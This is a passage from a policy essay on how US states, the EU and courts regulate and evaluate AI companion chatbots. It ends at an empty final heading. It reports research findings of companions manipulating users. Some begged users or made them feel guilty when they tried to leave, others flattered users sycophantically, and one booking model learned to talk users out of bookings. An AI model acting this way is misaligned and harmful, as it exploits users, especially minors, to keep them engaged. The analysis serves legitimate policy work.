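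The rules at the bottom of the table come closest to the provider's optimisation objective, but their breach is the hardest to prove.

### Notices and crisis replies

All twelve state laws require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI system. The EU's AI Act has required the same since 2 August 2026, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* describes how three of the state laws differ. California and Oregon require the notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. Washington requires it at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that, or every hour for minors. California and Oregon also require providers to remind minors every three hours to take a break.

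These notices should help with companions that claim to be human, as several did when Phillips asked them in November. They probably do little about flattery. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that a human had written a sycophantic reply made no clear difference to how they judged their conflict.

The twelve laws also require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. Oregon requires providers to use clinical expertise to decide what happens if a user remains in crisis after the referral, and Washington's protocol must also cover eating disorders. Providers in Oregon and Washington must publish how many referrals they made in the past year, and from July 2027 providers in California must report the number to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The number is hard to interpret because it rises if more users are in crisis, detection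 improves or false alarms increase. These reporting duties don't cover how long minors use the chatbot, what it writes when they try to leave, or which signals were used to train it.

### Oregon's rules on time and guilt

From 1 January 2027, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) limits how AI companions may reward minors. An operator that knows, or has grounds to think, that a user is under 18 must take reasonable measures to keep the companion from delivering rewards or affirmations "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" the minor spends with it. The rule covers both praise and points, whether they are given unpredictably or on a fixed schedule.

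A second clause in Oregon's law applies when a minor wants to end a conversation, use the companion less or delete the account. The companion must not respond with unsolicited messages of simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, or otherwise try to arouse guilt or sympathy. This would cover the companions that begged users to stay in the study by De Freitas and colleagues. Providers already had some reason to avoid the tactics the clause forbids. It probably wouldn't cover the most effective tactic, which is to arouse curiosity by hinting that the companion has one more thing to say.

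The law also covers fewer chatbots than its title suggests. A system counts as a companion only if it is designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Because all three features are required, a provider could try to escape the law by removing the unprompted questions. General assistants may fall outside it for the same reason, although Americans who use AI for personal purposes are far more likely to use ChatGPT than Character.AI.

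Anyone who suffers a loss or injury from a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The text doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each guilt-inducing reply is a violation, a teenager who received a hundred could claim $100,000, but if the whole design is one violation, the minimum is $1,000.

### Washington, California and New York

Washington's HB 2225 takes effect on the same day as Oregon's law and lists eight "manipulative engagement techniques" that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent with minors. They include prompting the user to return for emotional support, encouraging secrecy from parents, and presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. An offer to talk again tomorrow evening, like the one in the job example, could break this law if the user were 15. Washington also bans statements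 designed to discourage breaks, which might cover the hint that Oregon's law does not.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has no rule on engagement. According to Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026), the state has since passed SB 1119, which calls for operators to take reasonable measures against harmful behaviours and adds risk assessments and independent audits.

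New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, is the strictest of these laws. It restricts twelve categories of features for users under 18, and the state's attorney general can add more. The bill's sponsor described chatbots that simulate sadness when young users turn away from them. The law restricts this, along with flattery, personal opinions, and any suggestion that the system has human emotions. Statutes rarely mention what a system is optimised for, but this one also restricts optimising for engagement, though apparently only where that overrides safety guardrails.

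| | California SB 243 | Oregon SB 1546 | Washington HB 2225 | New York S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Those that remember, ask emotional questions unprompted and discuss personal matters | Human-like ones able to sustain a relationship | Those that give ongoing, adaptive replies |
| Who counts as a minor | Users the operator knows are minors | Users it knows or has reason to believe are minors | Users it knows are minors, and all users of bots aimed at minors | Everyone not shown to be an adult |
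| Praise | No rule | Banned if its purpose is to reinforce behaviour or maximise time | Banned if excessive and designed to create attachment or prolong use | Flattery and sycophancy restricted |
| Memory | No limit | No limit | No limit | Personal matters from an earlier session, or more than 12 hours old |

New York's law applies regardless of why a chatbot flatters a child, so nobody has to prove a purpose. But it covers features that produce the listed behaviour "at any point", and the Future of Privacy Forum, the think tank that published Gluck's comparison, warns that a single unexpected reply might make an operator liable. If a chatbot flattered children in only one of every 10,000 replies, a child who read 50 replies a day would have an 84% chance of seeing at least one such reply within a year, and 100,000 such children would see about 500 a day in total. No provider can get a language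 model's error rate to zero, so a maximum rate, measured in agreed tests, would be easier to comply with and to enforce.

The limit on memory has a similar weakness. In another of the Forum's examples, which Brinsa relays, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it. The chatbot may not be allowed to use the earlier mention of the allergy. There is good reason to limit memory, since user profiles made all 14 models tested by Bhattacharjee and colleagues more likely to agree when they shouldn't, but New York could have made an exception for physical safety with little downside.

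The states' other laws mostly rely on notices, crisis protocols and reasonable measures to protect minors. The table follows Tobey and colleagues.

| State | Starts | Which chatbots | Notable rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 2027 | Any that simulate human conversation | Providers must estimate users' ages; bots may not pose as doctors, dietitians or lawyers |
| Connecticut | 2027 | Any that simulate human conversation | No companion for minors if it is foreseeably capable of listed harms |
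| Georgia | 2027 | Human-like ones that sustain a relationship | Age estimates where sexual content is a risk; extra steps in repeated crises |
| Hawaii | In force | Human-like ones that sustain a relationship | No exception for business uses |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | 2027 | Any that simulate human conversation | Extra protections for minors |
| New York (2025 law) | In force | Human-like ones that sustain a relationship | No extra protections for minors |
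| Rhode Island | 2027 | Human-like ones that sustain a relationship | No extra protections for minors |

Connecticut's law, the most unusual of these, forbids offering a companion to minors at all if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, according to Tobey and colleagues. A large language model can produce almost anything if a user pushes long enough, so under a strict reading providers could offer few companions to teenagers. Under a lenient reading, compliance would depend on how much effort the provider had put into its safeguards, which is close to what other states mean by reasonable measures.

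### The EU's proposed rules for children

The EU still had no legal framework specific to AI companions in May 2026, according to Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service. Parliament had passed a resolution in November 2025 calling for a minimum age of 16 to use companions (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). An expert report for the Commission then recommended that providers be required to prove their services are safe for minors, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026).

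The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, is mainly about access to social media, but Article 14 would regulate companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

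Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, sets out the main duties. Providers would have to:

- avoid features and behaviours that simulate a personal relationship in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies";
- stop using information from a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it;
- assess the risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards.

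A chatbot inside a social network or game could not turn on automatically or encourage minors to use it. The safety exception to the memory rule should allow a warning about peanuts. The exception also matters in Roeingh's example of a child who mentioned suicidal thoughts the night before.

The effect of the first duty could depend on how "likely" is interpreted. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a relationship-seeking chatbot leads to one extra case of possible early dependency for every 23 users. Even that chatbot would comply if the duty only rules out designs that are likely to make the typical user dependent. But almost every friendly chatbot would breach the duty if it is enough that some of a million users are likely to become dependent. The regulation, or guidance under it, will need to specify what rate of dependence is too high and how to measure it.

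Providers would also have to predict dependence before release. Nobody has shown that any benchmark predicts it, so the first risk assessments will rest largely on judgement. Monitoring after release could correct them, but micro and small enterprises are exempt from it. Under the EU's usual definition, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 employees and takes in no more than €10 million a year. A company that small can run a companion app with a very large number of users.

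Parliament and the member states must still agree to the proposal. It sets no minimum age for chatbots, though it would bar children under 13 from having accounts on some social networks. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, asks for evidence to justify treating the two differently.

### EU rules that also protect adults

Article 5 of the AI Act already protects users of any age. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, so a regulator does not always have to prove what the provider intended.

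The article is hard to apply to companions in practice. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by the European consumer organisation BEUC and students at Sciences Po, concludes that uncertainty over which practices count as manipulative limits the article's use. A hint at unfinished business that keeps someone chatting for another minute is arguably manipulative, but losing a minute is not significant harm. Losing a thousand minutes in this way might be, if they replaced sleep or time with friends, but the regulator would then have to show that the hints caused the harm.

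The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, without requiring significant harm. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cases. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, but Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal.

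According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the proposal would count continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects from unfair influence. Manipulating a user into another half hour of conversation could therefore be unlawful even if the user spends nothing. The proposal's definition of vulnerability could also include personal circumstances serious enough to impair judgement. That might protect a 40-year-old whose marriage has just ended, who would not be covered by a rule for minors.

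The act also deals with addictive design. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that both this term and the KIDS Act's use of it are new to the operative provisions of EU law. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), users would be able to turn off addictive features. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026) summarises press reports that a leaked draft would extend the rules to AI systems that simulate relationships to prolong use.

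*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) objects that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. An off switch preserves the choice of a widower who enjoys his AI girlfriend. But few people change default settings, so a switch that starts on would probably help only those who already know they have a problem.

### How to prove a purpose

Oregon's purpose test assumes that somebody meant the praise to keep children talking, but training a model can produce praise that nobody intended. No court has yet interpreted the clause, so the last column of this table is a guess at how it would apply.

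| How the praise arose | Where the evidence would be | Does it have the forbidden purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff told the model to praise minors so they would stay | System prompt | Almost certainly |
| Training rewarded long conversations, and praise made them longer | Reward signals | Probably, even though nobody chose praise |
| Training rewarded thumbs-up ratings | Reward signals, and the reasons for choosing them | Only if staff chose ratings to increase use |
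| Staff released the candidate that brought most users back | A/B test results and the release decision | Uncertain, since the purpose lay in the choice and not in the praise |
| The model learned it from romantic fiction | Training data | Probably not |

The third row resembles a real case. Han and colleagues chose hearts as a training signal partly because users who gave more hearts were more likely to stay. A lawyer could use a document containing that rationale as evidence of purpose, even though the team never set out to make Meta AI flatter anyone.

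A provider's purpose can also develop after a feature is released. Suppose a provider finds in March that its character's compliments add four minutes to teenagers' conversations, and in September the compliments are still there. The provider may not have intended them at first, but it has now chosen to keep them, and a court could reasonably infer that it did so to prolong conversations. A provider that never ran the analysis would look more innocent, so a test based only on purpose rewards companies for not measuring the effects of their designs, or for not writing the results down. Oregon's duty to take reasonable measures may limit this, if courts decide that a reasonable operator would have checked.

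Other lawmakers have used wording with a similar problem. In Washington, the question is whether excessive praise is "designed to" create attachment. According to Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality*, critics say a British plan for age limits targets sexual content instead of design. If the plan covers only features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction", it may not apply to general assistants, even when people use them as companions.

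China's internet regulator came closest to banning an objective. Its December 2025 draft measures on human-like AI interaction told providers not to make replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence a design goal. The draft covered adults too, and required providers to give users an easy way to leave. The final measures may differ, so the draft may not reflect the rules that bind Chinese providers today. A ban on a goal would also be hard to enforce against a company that says it aims for user satisfaction, but whose training has led its model to encourage dependence because dependent users are satisfied.

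Rules about behaviour are much easier to check. To test compliance with Oregon's clause on guilt, a tester could open accounts as a 15-year-old, say goodbye 300 times and read the replies, without needing to know what the provider had intended. If none of the replies tried to arouse guilt, the true rate would probably be below 1% in conversations of that kind. Wording alone doesn't show whether praise is excessive, so a regulator could instead ask the provider for an A/B test with the praise removed. If minors then left sooner but liked the chatbot just as much, the provider would need to justify the praise.

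### Rules on features and rules on training

Article 14 of the KIDS Act targets constant empathy and agreement but does not expressly address model training. Roeingh criticises this omission because such behaviour can come from the way developers train and reinforce a model.

In one respect this gap is smaller than it seems, because Article 14 covers "system behaviors" as well as design features. A provider whose model had learned to foster dependence would have to change it, and often the only reliable way would be to retrain it. A rule on behaviour also covers sycophancy whatever its cause, which a rule against training on users' reactions would not.

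If the training objective stays the same, banning particular behaviours may just lead a chatbot to learn other harmful ones. When Williams and colleagues filtered out the worst conversations, their booking model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them. Under Oregon's law, a companion trained for long conversations might similarly stop making users feel guilty and learn to hint at secrets instead. Lawmakers can ban the new tactic too, but amending a law takes months or years, and training can produce another tactic within weeks. New York's attorney general and, under the Digital Fairness Act, the Commission could extend their lists of banned behaviours without a new law, which helps a little.

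The findings of S. 4199, a bill in Congress published on govinfo, warn that chatbots may steer users towards products "based on how the model was trained" and that safeguards weaken over long conversations.

A law on training could forbid providers from using minors' session lengths or return visits as a reward signal or to choose which model version to release. This would be clearer than a ban on designing for certain purposes, because the signals are in the provider's code and test reports. A provider could still get around it by rewarding heart reactions, which predict return visits, or by training on adults' data and offering the same model to children.

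A duty to keep records may be more useful. The law could require providers to document the signals they trained on, the figures they compared before each release, and what they knew at that point about the effects on minors. These records would make it possible to check why a forbidden behaviour appeared and whether the provider had accepted less safety in exchange for more use, though they would not prove harm. Combined with rules on behaviour, they would fill much of the gap that Roeingh describes without requiring legislators to write a reward function.

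### Why most rules protect only minors

Ten of the twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues reviewed add protections for minors, and most of the rules on engagement apply only to minors. The objection that such rules restrict users' autonomy is weaker for children. American legislators also have to consider the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A ban on chatbots flattering adults would be far harder to defend than rules for minors, and Gluck notes that Oregon's limits on simulated relationships may raise constitutional questions even for minors.

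The experimental evidence also shows effects on adults. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, companions used hints and begging to hold adults back when they tried to leave. Sycophantic replies have also made adults less willing to apologise. For children, lawmakers are relying mostly on surveys, individual tragedies and the reasonable assumption that children are no better than adults at resisting.

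Rules that protect only minors also depend on identifying them. California's SB 243 applies its extra rules only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives providers a reason not to find out. Oregon's rules apply when the operator "has reason to believe" that a user is a minor, which partly reduces that incentive. New York instead requires providers to give every user the child's version until the user is shown to be an adult.

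Age estimation can wrongly restrict adults. About 2.1 million of Character.AI's 21 million American accounts belong to minors, according to the attorneys general's figures. If an age estimator caught 90% of the minors and wrongly flagged 10% of the adults, it would flag 1.89 million of each. Half of the people given the restricted version would be adults, who would then have to show an identity document or accept the restrictions.

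Some rules could apply to everyone. Forbidding a companion to beg users to stay when they say goodnight takes away nothing they asked for, and enforcing the rule doesn't require knowing their age. Limits on romance, warmth or memory do take away things users may want, so it makes sense to reserve the strictest limits for children.

### Federal bills and attempts to override the states

Several bills in the US Congress would create national rules.

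- The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff unveiled on 23 June, is one of the broadest, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would require safety by design, parental settings and independent audits, and ban advertising targeted at children.
- The CHATBOT Act of April 2026 concentrates on parental controls. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* adds that a separate bill to restrict AI chatbots for children left its Senate committee on a 22–0 vote.
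- The Addictive Design Act, which Representative Becca Balint introduced in July, would ban a list of features for minors, according to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026). They include typing bubbles, avatars, stored personal information and conversations of more than two hours. Penalties could reach $5,000 per affected minor.

Balint's list makes breaches easy to prove, because anyone can see whether a chatbot shows a typing bubble. But none of the experiments on companions has separately tested whether the bubble does any harm. A provider could also remove every item on the list while still training its characters to keep children talking.

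A national law could replace the state laws or set a minimum that states may exceed. Efforts to override the states began before most of these laws existed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a federal law to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one exempted child safety protections from the override it proposed. State rules for children are therefore probably less likely to be overridden than rules on how chatbots treat adults would be, which gives state legislators another reason to limit their laws to minors.

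### The objections from ITIF

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, opposes much of this legislation. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), it objects to a patchwork of state laws and to rules copied from those for social media. It argues that parents should be the first to address worries about the time children spend with chatbots or their attachment to them, because families differ and parental controls can reflect that. It considers the CHATBOT Act flawed but right to give parents this role.

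The complaint about the patchwork of state laws is partly justified. A provider can handle different reminder intervals by using the shortest everywhere. Complying with both California and New York is harder, because California requires reasonable measures, risk assessments and audits, while New York's law applies to what the chatbot actually wrote, whatever process the provider followed. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says New York's law could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools. A small provider may simply block teenagers, including those who only want help with schoolwork. These problems are a reason for a good national standard, but overriding state laws before Congress passes one would leave children with less protection.

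Copying rules from social media is a mistake where chatbots work differently. A ban on infinite scrolling, for example, doesn't stop a chatbot character from saying it will be lonely if the user leaves. But the better parts of the Oregon and Washington laws were clearly written with chatbots in mind, as was Article 14.

Parental controls depend on parents knowing what their children do. Galissaire reports a YouGov survey, commissioned by the think tank interface, of 970 French children and teenagers and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with it. Controls are still worth having because some parents will use them well, but they are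 a poor substitute for a safer default. Parents also can't switch off a tendency to flatter that the provider has trained into the model.

ITIF (2026) directs its sharpest criticism at the Digital Fairness Act, calling addictive design a "made-up category". It says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that the features in question cause addiction. It asks why books and television should not be regulated too if the test is "compulsive" or "excessive" use.

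ITIF is largely right about the clinical evidence on chatbots too. No trial has shown that a design feature causes addiction in the medical sense. In the French survey, 92% of teenagers who used generative AI said they spent more time than they would like on at least one of the tools, but Galissaire warns against reading this as a sign of addiction. Still, a law can forbid a manipulative sales technique without a medical diagnosis, and the same should apply to chatbots. The experiments on goodbyes found that certain replies keep people in a conversation they have said they want to leave, without their enjoying the extra time. A novel can also be hard to put down, but a chatbot can detect that a user is leaving and generate a reply to keep them there. Lawmakers would have a stronger case if they dropped the word "addictive" and banned such replies.

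## Who should evaluate the effects

A ban on replies that keep people from leaving works only if somebody reads the replies and somebody can act when a provider breaks the rule. Finding out whether a companion makes teenagers lonelier over a year also takes surveys and usage logs. No existing body has the data, independence, expertise and power to do all of this.

| Evaluator | Access to data | Independence | Expertise | Power to require changes |
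|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | Complete | None | High in engineering, uneven in psychology | Complete |
| Providers' advisory councils | What the provider shares | Limited, since the provider appoints them | High in mental health | None |
| Regulators | What the law lets them demand | High towards companies, but exposed to politics | Often thin | Orders and fines |
| Courts | Documents relevant to a case | High | Borrowed from expert witnesses | Damages and orders, often years later |
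| Independent auditors | What a contract or law gives them | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Varies | None of their own |
| Academic researchers | Public products, sometimes shared data | High, unless they rely on the provider | High | None |
| Government AI institutes | Models, mostly by agreement | High, but they need providers' goodwill | High in testing AI | None in Britain |

### Providers and the experts they appoint

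Providers can see more of the effects on users than anyone else, but only if they look for them. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Executives noticed a problem that March because users emailed them to say that ChatGPT was explaining the mysteries of the universe. The reporters later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI published its own estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania. It could probably have produced one much earlier, since it needed only its own logs and classifiers.

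That autumn OpenAI also formed a council of outside experts on mental health and human-computer interaction. Such a council may improve a product, but it can't stop a release. At about the same time, before the council had given its advice, OpenAI announced that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. It said it would ask the council how these might affect users' well-being.

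### What the FTC asked companion providers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, can order companies to answer questions for a study even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It defined companions broadly enough to include ChatGPT.

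The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to describe, among other things:

- how it makes money from the product, and any link it has drawn between income and engagement;
- what it has done to make chats longer or more frequent, including features that had this effect without being designed for it;
- how it tested for harm before and after release, which safeguards it rejected and why, and who approved each version;
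- any research, including A/B tests, on harm to users or on the length and frequency of chats;
- concerns about harm that its own employees raised.

The agency also asked for monthly figures on the minutes a day that typical and very heavy users spend with each product, broken down by age. Full answers would settle many questions that outsiders can only guess at, such as whether companion providers knew that particular features kept children talking.

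However, the FTC asked for existing research and did not order new studies, so a company that had never studied dependence would have had little to hand over. The FTC also sent no orders to the companies behind Replika, Chai, PolyBuzz and Talkie, although PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulative replies to users' goodbyes in the study by De Freitas and colleagues.

As of early December 2026, the FTC doesn't appear to have published any results. If it publishes them, it will combine or anonymise confidential business information. With only seven recipients, readers could often guess which figure belongs to OpenAI, so the agency may have to leave out some of the most useful numbers.

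Enforcement would require a step beyond the companion study. Commissioner Mark Meador wrote when the study began that the FTC should not hesitate to act if later inquiries showed violations. In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the subpoenas followed in October. It is unclear whether the investigation or the subpoenas draw on the companion study.

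Political support for such work can also disappear. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that in 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children. The Washington Post mocked the agency as a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers.

Regulators can act faster when a violation is easier to prove. Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika in February 2023 and fined its developer €5 million in 2025 over its handling of personal data and lack of age checks, without having to show that Replika had made anyone lonelier.

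### ChatGPT and the EU's Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated part of ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). That part now falls under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

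It is still unclear how far these duties cover ordinary conversations. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that ChatGPT qualified through its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many chats involve no web search. The paper argues that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission disagrees, the duties might cover ChatGPT's advice to the woman with the job only when ChatGPT searches the web.

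The law lets researchers collect whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which won't reveal much about dependence because conversations are private. Researchers who pass official vetting can also request internal data to study systemic risks, including risks to minors and mental well-being, and to check whether OpenAI's safeguards work. A provider can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it must then propose another way to supply the data.

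These rights have already had some effect elsewhere. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The dedicated companions mostly escape these rules. Even Character.AI had less than half the EU threshold in monthly users worldwide in May 2026. Counting users is a poor way to find the services most likely to make a lonely teenager dependent, though it is a reasonable way to find those that could affect an election.

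### What lawsuits can reveal and decide

Courts can make a provider hand over documents that no researcher could get. The two best-known cases concern teenagers who died by suicide, and neither has produced a finding about how the chatbot's design affected the teenager.

| | *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | *Raine v. OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | October 2024, in a federal court in Florida | August 2025, in a state court in San Francisco |
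| What the family alleges | Chatbots designed to seem human drew a 14-year-old into dependence | ChatGPT's design isolated a 16-year-old and encouraged him |
| The company's defence | The First Amendment protects the chatbot's output | The boy misused ChatGPT |
| What the court has decided | Most claims could proceed | The case will run alongside similar ones |
| Findings about the design | None before the settlement | None so far |

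The main ruling in *Garcia* came in May 2025. The judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, so the company could have raised the argument again. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes this as a rejection of the free speech defence. She also treated the chatbot as a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), whereas OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service. The distinction matters because under strict product liability, a family has to prove that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that the company was careless.

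When deciding whether a case may proceed, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not establish that Character.AI had designed its chatbots to create dependence. A jury might have decided that later, but in January 2026 the parties agreed in principle to settle *Garcia* and four related suits on confidential terms, with no admission of liability, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (2026). The settlement may well have been right for the families, but it left the public without an answer about whether the chatbots were designed to create dependence.

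In *Raine*, the *First Amended Complaint* makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the parents allege that OpenAI knew that capturing users' emotional reliance would bring market dominance. They also point out that OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion after it released GPT-4o. This increase is weak evidence of a motive, because investors had many other reasons to value the company more highly. Internal documents about why OpenAI chose particular rewards or features would be much stronger evidence.

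OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) combined *Raine* with 11 other cases, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The judge paused all twelve cases until a trial judge could take over, and nobody could file motions to force the release of documents during the pause.

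Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents many of the plaintiffs, expects three more suits that it announced in October to join the same proceeding, which focuses on GPT-4o. OpenAI has already retired that model from ChatGPT, so a verdict may come years too late to protect the model's users. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge declined to pause a separate suit over two deaths. Different courts could therefore reach different conclusions about OpenAI's conduct.

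Lawsuits against Meta over social media have allowed outsiders to debate some of its internal research. Filings unsealed in November 2025 described a study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs accuse Meta of burying the result, while Meta says it stopped the project because the method was flawed. The OpenAI cases have so far revealed less about how the company chooses its models than leaks to newspapers have.

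Courts sometimes act quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days a judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. An urgent order about one account is much easier to make than a ruling on whether a model's design is defective.

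Courts also judge individual cases, whereas population studies measure effects on the overall rate. In their petition to combine the first cases, the plaintiffs put ChatGPT's weekly American users at 67.7 million. At the national suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year, about 9,500 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. A death after long conversations with a chatbot therefore doesn't by itself show that the chatbot raises the rate. But if ChatGPT did raise the rate among its users by 1%, about 95 more people would die each year, far too few to stand out in national statistics. A court might still recognise one of these cases by reading the person's conversations closely.

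State governments can ask for broader remedies than a single family can. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight attorneys general filed separate suits in October. The main accusation, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also allege that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency, citing the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence. To prove the most serious of these allegations, the states will probably need to show what OpenAI knew, which makes its internal test results central.

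### Researchers, government institutes and auditors

Academic researchers can test a public chatbot without asking permission. De Freitas and colleagues did this in their study of goodbyes, but they could not find out why the apps replied as they did or what happened to users later. Researchers need the provider's cooperation to learn these things, which makes their work less independent. OpenAI's employees helped run the trial with MIT, and the company could have declined to take part in a study that looked likely to embarrass it.

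The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body with many of the skills that regulators lack. Its work on emotional reliance includes the British survey of emotional use and the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots. It also studied posts by members of a large Reddit forum for companion users during service outages. Some described anxiety, disturbed sleep and other signs resembling withdrawal. Outages are a useful test because users don't choose when they happen, but the posts provide no evidence about users who stayed calm and did something else.

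The institute can't order a provider to change a product. Its researchers also had to alter the model's internal activity for their trial, so they used Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download. They could not have altered ChatGPT's internal activity without OpenAI's help.

Outside testers sometimes confirm that a provider has improved. In October 2025 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found large improvements, though GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. These results are more convincing than OpenAI's own tests, but neither group could require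 OpenAI to fix the problems they found.

A legal duty to commission audits would make such testing regular. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their rival California ballot proposals on children's safety into one that included independent audits. The state has since passed SB 1119, which also provides for them. No audit under that law appears to be public yet, so it's too early to judge how thorough the audits will be.

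An audit's independence depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Digital Services Act, providers choose and pay their own auditors, although the act limits other business between them. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Economists tested a remedy at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and rechecking some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less. The effects of chatbots are harder to measure than air pollution, so auditors have even more room to be lenient.

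### Whether to make independent evaluation compulsory

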